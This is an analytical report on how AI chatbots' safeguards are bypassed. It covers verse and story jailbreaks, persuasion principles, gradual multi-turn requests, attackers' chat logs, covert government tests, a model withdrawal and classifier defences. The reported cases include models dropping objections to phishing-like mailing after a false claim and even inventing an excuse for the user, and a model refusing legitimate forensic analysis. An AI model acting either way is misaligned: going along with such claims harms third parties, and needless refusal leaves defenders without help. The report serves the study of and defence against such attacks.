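The strongest evidence in the study is its comparison of prose requests with machine-written verse versions of the same requests. With one try for each version, verse raised the success rate about fivefold on average, and the increase was large for seven of the nine developers. The "18 times" in the paper's abstract appears to come from a single model, Qwen3-Max, which went from 3% to 55%.

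"Universal" is also too strong. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano didn't comply with any of the 20 poems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with machine-written verse (0.6%) than with prose (2.3%). On OpenAI and Anthropic models, the hand-written poems worked much more often than the machine-written ones. Skilled writing may be part of the reason, but the two sets also contain different requests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human writing alone.

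Some kinds of request worked much better than others. The poems about injecting malicious code and cracking passwords each succeeded on 84% of the models, while one about psychological abuse succeeded on 24%. In the larger set, the success rate for privacy violations rose from 8% to 53% and the rate for sexual content from 12% to 37%.

Bisconti and colleagues also report that small models resisted poetry better than large ones. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the machine-written verse succeeded 1.5% of the time against GPT-5 nano, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 6.1% against the full model. They suggest that a small model may fail to find the harmful request behind the metaphors, or may refuse whenever it can't interpret a text.

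Other model families don't fit this pattern. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, complied with 23% of the requests written in verse, and the larger gpt-oss-120b complied with 9%. Qwen3 32B complied more often than the larger Qwen3-Max, and Google's three models were within two percentage points of one another. A model's developer predicted its behavior much better than its size did.

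### Objections to the poetry study

Icaro Lab published a harmless sample poem about baking a cake but withheld the actual jailbreak poems for safety reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security) and called on the lab to release its data. He later added a link to a rebuttal of the paper.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's post relayed a harsher complaint from David Gerard, who criticises the AI industry on the site Pivot to AI. Gerard called the paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper". Seven of its ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, which offers services related to ethical AI, so the company could benefit from alarming results. That is a good reason to check the results independently, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

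Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, raises more specific objections from a literary scholar's viewpoint. He says the study doesn't separate the effects of rhyme, metre and metaphor or control for the text's complexity or novelty, so equally strange prose might have worked just as well. He also objects that an AI model wrote most of the poems and AI models judged the answers, and notes that nobody had independently replicated the result. He ran no tests himself and accepts that the weakness is real.

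The evaluation was circular because its three judges, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, were also among the 25 models under test. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the 1,200 machine poems. An answer counted as harmful if two of the three judges labelled it that way.

The judges' instructions were also lenient. An answer could count as harmful for "affirmative or compliant engagement" alone, even if it contained no usable detail. Five people checked 600 answers and agreed strongly with the judges, according to the paper, which gives no figure for the agreement. But they followed the same instructions, so they would also have counted empty answers as harmful. The researchers describe their success rates as a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with counting such answers.

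The 62% also has no prose baseline. The paper's plan was to pair each hand-written poem with an equivalent prose request, but its results don't include that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the poetry.

The lab has answered some of this in later work. It still refuses to publish the poems or the models' answers, but *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) offers controlled access, case by case, to researchers with a legitimate interest. The paper doesn't discuss DEXAI's commercial interest. A second follow-up addresses Queiroz's question about which parts of a poem matter.

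### Rhyme, metaphor and missing words

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode turned off. On AILuminate, the model gave harmful answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the machine-written poems. Three AI judges labelled the answers and people then checked them, so careless judging is less likely to explain the whole effect.

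The researchers took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one feature at a time. Removing the rhyme from the poems turned 5 of the 30 harmful answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. No single feature had a much larger effect, and the average change was about 16%.

The seven successes with rhyme turned out to come from word choice. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced blunt words for the harmful subject with softer synonyms. The model responded differently when they put the explicit terms back into the poems or took them out of the prose, but not when they swapped more neutral words.

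So part of the apparent poetry effect may come from leaving out the words that usually trigger a refusal. The instructions for the machine conversion support this explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 was told to mask the harmful request as well as write a poem. A test of verse alone would keep those words in both the prose and verse versions.

*Which Words a Model Fears* found that replacing trigger words did little to make the answers more harmful, so vocabulary probably isn't the full explanation. Sorokoletova and colleagues think that softer words and an accumulation of stylistic oddities work together.

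They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. They summarised the attention during the first 50 tokens of each answer in 72 numbers. A simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, similar classifiers correctly predicted whether the answer would be harmful only about 66% of the time.

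The researchers conclude that the model recognises a poem but still fails to refuse. That may be right, but the first number is less impressive than it looks, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests and had different punctuation. Almost any measurement of the model would distinguish them. The weaker result shows only that these 72 numbers carry little information about refusal. The decision to refuse may happen in parts of the model that the study didn't examine.

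A smaller experiment in the same paper used 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests on the four subjects of the original hand-written set, and people labelled the answers. Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose requests. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a fairly large effect of poetry, and the experiment tested only one model. But the prose rate of 30% is three times the rate for AILuminate prose, which suggests that a high success rate for hand-written poems may partly reflect the choice of requests.

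### Harmful instructions in a story

The lab's other follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, replaced the poems with 40 short science-fiction stories. The researchers hid a harmful procedure in the plot of each story and asked the model for a literary analysis. They based the task on the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who divided folktales into a fixed set of plot functions. The assignment leads the model to explain the procedure as part of the plot, without a direct request for it.

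They tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro, again with a single message per attempt. The average success rate was 71%, compared with 62% for the hand-written poems.

| Model | Hand-written poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 56% |
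| Llama 4 Scout | 70% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% |

Success rates changed most for the models that had resisted poetry. GPT-5 nano's rate went from 0% with poems to 38% with stories, so whatever had protected it from the poems didn't carry over to the stories. Model size made little difference this time. Stories about manipulation and hacking succeeded 95% and 90% of the time, while those about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI succeeded about half the time.

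These figures are less reliable than the ones for machine-written verse. There is again no prose baseline, so some of the requests might have worked without a story. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which stories they cover. One is described as covering all 40, while others with the same average of 71.3% are described as covering only the ten most effective. Neither description quite fits rates such as 94% and 71%, because one answer per story would give multiples of 2.5% for 40 stories and multiples of 10% for ten. If the results come from the ten best stories, the average for all 40 would be lower.

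This method also requires the attacker to put a harmful procedure into the story before the model can analyse it. If the model only repeats the procedure in tidier form, the attacker learns little, yet the judges could count the answer as harmful. Bisconti and colleagues describe the hidden material as a seed that the models build on, but they don't measure how much the models added.

The security company F5 announced in *Adversarial Tales* (2026) that it had added the technique to its monthly tests of AI models. F5 repeats Icaro Lab's success rates and gives none of its own for the stories, so this isn't a replication. All the success rates above for poems and stories come from Icaro Lab and its university partners. F5 notes that the Claude models, which resisted the stories best as a group, also lead its general security ranking.

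### Unfamiliar forms, fiction or lenient judges

One explanation is that refusal training contains few examples in these forms. This fits the translation results best, since GPT-4's refusals held up in widely used languages and failed in rare ones. It also fits the finding that explicit words affect refusals, because a model trained mostly on blunt requests may come to rely on blunt words to identify what it should refuse.

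Researchers could check this with an experiment like Andriushchenko and Flammarion's on the past tense. They could train a model to refuse harmful requests in a few kinds of verse, then test it on other kinds, on stories and on harmless poems. If refusals spread only to similar verse, a lack of examples was probably the main problem. If the model began refusing harmless poems, it would have learned to avoid poetry.

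Fiction could itself help a jailbreak succeed, because a story or metaphor may signal that nobody intends to act on the answer. The old role-play scripts tried to do the same. This can't explain why translation into Zulu works, since translation adds no fiction. It is a more plausible explanation for stories, although they also give the model a legitimate task that competes with refusing. Bisconti and colleagues accept that the stories probably work for several reasons.

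There is only a little evidence against the idea that poetic style itself leads models to give harmful answers. In one example that Sorokoletova and colleagues print, adding or removing figurative language made no difference to whether the answer was harmful. A better test would use four versions of each request, all containing the same explicit words: plain prose, prose fiction, verse without a story, and verse with one. This would separate the effect of verse from that of fiction. The stories would also need a version without the literary analysis.

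Lenient judges could account for some of the measured success, but probably not most of it. They might count a vague interpretation of a poem as harmful because it sounds cooperative. The same judges found harmful answers to 72% of the poems given to DeepSeek's models and 5% of those given to Anthropic's, so they didn't flag every response. But Anthropic's models may simply have refused, which is easy to judge, so the low figure is weak evidence of how the judges treat vague answers. Human ratings of how specifically and usefully each answer addresses the original request would be better evidence.

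None of the poetry or story experiments measured whether the answers were correct. Poetic language could lower their quality if the model has to guess what a metaphor refers to, much as GPT-4 confused a computer script with a play. Researchers could measure any loss by repeating Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics test with the problems written in verse.

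## Claims of permission, persuasion and gradual requests

Some users get past a refusal by asking openly and adding a reason, such as claiming to own the computer they want to break into, or by using social pressure that works on people. Others start with a harmless request and ask for a little more each time. Researchers have tested persuasion in large controlled experiments. The evidence on false reasons is messier, but some of it comes from real attackers' chat logs.

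### Persuasion principles

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of human persuasion also work on a chatbot. Most of the team work at the Wharton School. Another member is Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose books made the principles famous.

Researchers ran 28,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In half, the user asked the model to call them a jerk, and in the other half the user asked how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. To test an appeal to authority, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. On average, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts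 and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

The team has since published a more careful study in the journal PNAS, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They dropped the insult and asked for help making six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the rates without and with each principle.

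| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (the model first grants a milder request) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
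| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity or family tie) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |
| Average | 28% → 67% | 39% → 77% | 35% → 51% |

In the 2025 study's control conditions, GPT-4o mini answered the same question about lidocaine between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on which supposedly neutral text came with it. That range is far wider than the average effect of persuasion, so some of that effect may just be the model's sensitivity to wording.

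The number of conversations also makes the 2025 study look broader than it is. The researchers repeated each of 28 combinations of request, principle and condition 1,000 times, so the results are very precise for those prompts but weak evidence about other ways of flattering a model or claiming to be in a hurry. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed. The researchers warn against reading the results as a ranking.

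Asking about lidocaine isn't very dangerous, and the judge checked only whether the model complied. The reaction in the paper's sample answer would produce a different molecule, so an answer counted as successful could be useless to someone who followed it.

The 2026 study fixes several of these problems. The researchers drew their substances from US lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, and scored partial answers separately from full ones. They also ran a pilot and kept only substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This is a sensible way to test whether persuasion has an effect, because an effect is harder to see when a request always fails or always succeeds. But the study doesn't show whether persuasion would work on requests that models refuse every time, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

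Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In one of the largest increases, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a family member instead of a stranger. The article also says the odds of compliance more than doubled, which overstates the main result. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.9, and the compliance rate rose by a factor of about 1.5.

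The average increase was 16 points, much smaller than in 2025. Meincke and colleagues say this is because the models were stronger and the insult was an easier request. The second reason doesn't fit their data, because persuasion added 39 points for the insult and 38 for lidocaine. Stronger models are a more likely cause, although the prompts changed too.

The models sometimes identified flattery in the reasoning they wrote before answering. The researchers left reasoning on throughout, so they can't say how much it helped. They also tested the smaller, cheaper models in each company's range, although Latif and colleagues' audit found that persuasive wording had some effect on larger Claude models too.

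### Why agreeing once makes a difference

The Wharton team attributes the effect of persuasion to how models are trained. Models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their word. A compliment or an expert's name often comes just before someone agrees to something, so a model may learn to continue the pattern. People who rate answers during training then reward the model for being polite and cooperative. On this account, persuasion is an example of competing objectives.

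This is plausible but hard to test, and the effect of commitment may have a simpler explanation. In the 2026 version, the user first asked how to make a related substance that the model would discuss, then asked for the regulated one. The first answer might have helped by providing a worked example to adapt.

In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for a related substance as a favour. Models complied with only 24% to 31% of these prompts, compared with 83% when they had written the first answer themselves. A worked example alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and it seems to matter that the model has already agreed once, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

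A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, and once the assistant has given full instructions, the conversation is more likely to continue with more of them. This doesn't require anything like a human wish to be consistent. The agreeable openings that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 work similarly within a single answer.

### Gradual requests

A user can also work toward a harmful request gradually over a longer conversation. They begin with a question that the model should answer, then ask follow-up questions that each go slightly further, often referring to what the model has already written. If the model refuses, they can go back a step and try a different approach. They can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own.

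Most safety benchmarks would miss this because they send one prompt and judge one answer. The networking company Cisco criticized them for this in a 2026 study that compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. According to CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026), the study found significantly worse risks in longer conversations for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Amazon.

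The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For some of the 15 models, however, attacks succeeded less often in the longer conversations.

Part of the increase may come from having more chances. By the formula for repeated tries, about ten single prompts would be enough to take GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to its multi-turn rate:

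1 − (1 − 0.0274)^10 ≈ 0.24

Six or seven would do the same for Gemini 3 Pro. In practice it would take more, because some requests are harder than others. To find out whether gradual escalation works better than asking again, researchers would need to give single prompts as many tries as the conversation has turns.

Extra chances can't explain why some models did better over several turns. A longer conversation may reveal the user's aim, making a harmful request easier to recognise.

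In July 2026, Cisco tested biological requests and reported a bigger jump in the success rate, from 8% to 88%. That is alarming because real help with such requests could do enormous damage, but success rates don't measure whether the answers were correct.

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when customers distrust the models' built-in safeguards. The study is slightly more credible because it also reports models that improved over several turns, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have had no reason to include.

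### Attackers' chat logs

Experiments can show that a trick works, but not that anyone uses it. The best evidence of actual use comes from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. In August 2026, Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described prompt logs from people who used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for hacking, fraud and spam. Talos obtained the logs because the users had accidentally exposed them online.

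Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others said they were taking part in a Capture the Flag contest, in which people break into practice systems, or in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws.

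The operator of one bulk e-mail operation wanted to send "account updates" to tens of millions of people to find out which addresses still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and described the plan as close to phishing. It dropped its objection entirely when the operator claimed to have once run a site whose users had supplied the addresses. It also came up with an innocent explanation, which the operator hadn't offered, for why some of the datasets were named after other companies. Talos looked into the site and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had harvested people's address books and sent invitations to contacts who had never joined.

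In another case, the user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network and asked for a tool to flood it with traffic. The model began to object when the user seemed to be controlling nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then it had already written the basic tool.

One user saved a statement to the assistant's memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every new session started with that claim. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus avoided arguing with the models by dividing their attacks among more than a dozen AI agents and describing each agent's job in neutral terms, so that no agent had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

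Models did sometimes stick to their refusals. They asked several users for proof of authorisation, such as a link to a bounty programme or a written agreement. One model refused to change anything on a live system, whatever the programme's rules. Another resisted a Spanish-speaking attacker for a long time. The attacker eventually switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, so the refusals delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

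Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" and presents the evidence mainly through case studies, one covering five sessions and another covering 64. The case studies show that attackers use these claims and that the claims often work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The sample is also skewed because it includes only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and more skilled attackers may use different methods. Someone who gave up after a refusal would probably leave a short, dull log that no one would write about. That would make the models look easier to fool than they are.

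Novices who got past the refusals could build malicious tools that technically worked, but they struggled to improve or use them. Experienced attackers gained much more.

### Claims that a model can't check

A false reason poses a different problem from a disguised request. Translating a request into Zulu or putting it in the past tense leaves what the user wants much the same, so a model that understood every version well enough could refuse them all. But suppose someone asks for help finding weaknesses in a company's server and claims that the company has hired them. The model should help only if the claim is true. True and false claims can be worded identically, so the model can't distinguish them from the text alone, however well it understands it.

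Talos researchers had 64 sessions from one Brazilian Portuguese speaker, much more evidence than a chatbot usually has, and still couldn't establish whether the work was authorised. The user had a report attributed to a security company, kept test spreadsheets and worked on a staging system, all of which suggested a real consultant. But the user also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website.

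How much a claim should count depends on who makes it. In terms of odds:

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make it / share of dishonest users who make it)

Suppose nine in ten people who ask for a certain kind of security help are honest, so the odds that a user is honest are 9 to 1. If half of the honest users say they have permission and only a tenth of the dishonest ones do, the claim raises those odds to 45 to 1, which would be a good reason to help.

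But lying is easy, so once attackers learn that the claim works, all of them can make it, and the odds that it is true fall to 4.5 to 1. The claim then counts slightly against the user, but more than four out of five people who make it are still telling the truth. A model that refused them all would turn away far more honest users than attackers.

Those refusals can cause harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which asked its main cloud-based model to analyse the forensic data. The model refused, which delayed the response. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said he had hoped for more protection from the models, but acknowledged that they also have to support professional vulnerability researchers.

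Asking for proof may put off a lazy attacker, but anyone can paste in a link to a real bounty programme or write a convincing letter. A developer could check users' identities and contracts outside the conversation, which would be more reliable but would exclude legitimate users who can't easily prove what they do.

Persuasion is easier to handle, at least in principle, than a claim of permission, which would affect whether the model should help if it were true. Praise, a deadline or a family tie has no bearing on whether the model should explain how to make a controlled drug, even when it's genuine. A model could ignore all of them without turning away anyone it ought to help.

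The difficulty also depends on the request. Many people have good reasons to test a server's security, so the model can't ignore the reason a user gives. But very few have a good reason to ask for a detailed plan to kill a crowd, and a developer can decide that no unverified explanation is enough.

### Covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok handled requests of that kind in spring 2026. The findings, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), became public on November 18.

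The investigators asked two of the platforms for help with a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or removing information. The investigators got around them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". In less than 12 hours, each platform had produced a plan that GAO judged viable.

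*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes how the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with prepared prompts from academic studies and from the research organisations National Institute of Standards and Technology and MITRE. These failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answer, and that worked.

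This suggests that developers had done a decent job of blocking published tricks but hadn't stopped a person who kept adapting. GAO kept the investigators' methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of their success was due to false reasons, persuasion, gradual steps or persistence.

GAO did more to check the answers than most jailbreak studies do. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies. They visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the suggested materials would trigger any reporting requirements. They didn't build or attack anything, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

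OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, just under 1%, fell short of its current policies. GAO still obtained a plan it considered viable. The three responses may have contained the crucial information, or responses that seemed acceptable separately may have added up to something dangerous. In either case, a low failure rate per response offers little assurance if an attacker can keep the conversation going.

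The tests can't rank the four chatbots, because GAO assigned the scenarios at random, tried only one on each platform and didn't reveal which platform produced which plan. One test per platform is also too few for a meaningful success rate. Professional investigators played the ordinary users, and they may have been better at getting around the safety filters than actual ordinary users.

The companies also raised a fair objection. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), they pointed out that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but argues that the danger lies in how quickly the chatbots put it together, in hours instead of weeks or months. That may well be right, though GAO would have needed a second group of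 investigators working without a chatbot to measure the difference.

The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests in May. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January 2027 (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). A second round of covert tests would be a better way to find out whether the changes have worked.

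## The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks because of an order from the US government. Researchers at Amazon had asked the model for help with some code, and its answers identified security flaws that its safeguards normally stopped it from revealing. Officials treated this as a national security threat. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

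### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 produced working exploits for the Firefox browser in 88% of trials, compared with 9% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with safety classifiers. It handed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

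Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the company about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials too. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

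The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Export rules can apply inside the country because the government counts giving a foreign national access as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

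The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

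### How serious the bypass was

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request about security but helped when they asked for ordinary programming assistance. Turning its answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She considers the requests a normal part of defending software and doesn't think they bypassed anything.

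Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, these particular answers gave an attacker almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique, because a flaw that Haiku can exploit is a poor test of whether the same wording would get Fable 5 to find something that only Fable 5 could find. An experiment with harder flaws would answer that question, but Anthropic's account doesn't include one.

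The administration described a much bigger failure, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said it knew of only one potential jailbreak that anyone had shared with the government. The public details fit Anthropic's version better, although Anthropic chose the outside expert and ran the comparison with weaker models itself.

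A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it responded. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about the timing. An official claimed that talks had already gone on for hours early that Friday.

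The order is also a poor guide to the severity of the bypass because the government had other grievances. Herrera and Nolan describe a bitter dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision.

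### Pliny's separate claim

In a case unrelated to Amazon's finding, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly after the release to have jailbroken Fable 5 by using several AI agents to prompt it. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but the separate classifiers were still running.

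Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic uses the word only for a bypass of its core safeguards that gives meaningful help with something highly dangerous. The broader definition includes talking a model out of a refusal, even if the answer is useless. Pliny may therefore have jailbroken the model in the broader sense without getting past Anthropic's core safeguards.

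### Training a classifier on generated examples

Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers, both about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's protection against hacking follows the same approach.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. For chemistry, the rules allow explanations of schoolwork and block advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples or adds known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The harmless examples help keep the classifier from blocking the whole subject.

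This is a sensible way to address mismatched generalisation, such as GPT-4's failure to refuse requests in Zulu. A developer who generates examples by computer can easily add another language or style, but must first think to add it.

The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the request and an output classifier that checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. Even if an attacker disguised the request, the output classifier could therefore still stop the answer once harmful material began to appear.

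The researchers measured what each part contributed by replaying a sample of attacks from paid testers. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of refusal training, because the testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

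The paper's two main results come from different versions of the system. For the first result, about 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were seeking a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. No tester got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

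A later version was practical, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. But human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking an earlier version that Anthropic couldn't have sold, so their results don't show how well the later one resists human attackers.

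### Cheaper classifiers with fewer false alarms

Testers later got around the 2025 design by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the chatbot answer in substitute terms that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to reduce that cost.

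Their final system starts with a probe, which costs almost nothing because the chatbot produces the internal activity it reads anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four versions. A bypass is serious if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the eight test questions.

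| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 tries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 tries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 tries | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 tries | 0.050% |

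The final system used about one fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier. The evidence that it was more robust is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

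A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is tolerable. Ordinary conversations rarely come close to chemical weapons, which helps keep the rate low. Hacking is much harder to filter without blocking legitimate work, because much of the relevant knowledge is part of everyday programming. At Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without a switch to the weaker model, so up to one in 20 may have had at least one switch. That figure also covers biology and other subjects, and counts sessions instead of requests, but it suggests far more noticeable disruption.

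### What "over 99%" leaves out

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to be unusually strict. They blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a harmful request would have to look very safe to get through. The company calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and says that Amazon's technique got past some of it but did not reach the dangerous material.

Tests before launch were mostly encouraging. In a public contest, testers made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Another tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. But Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of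 an attack.

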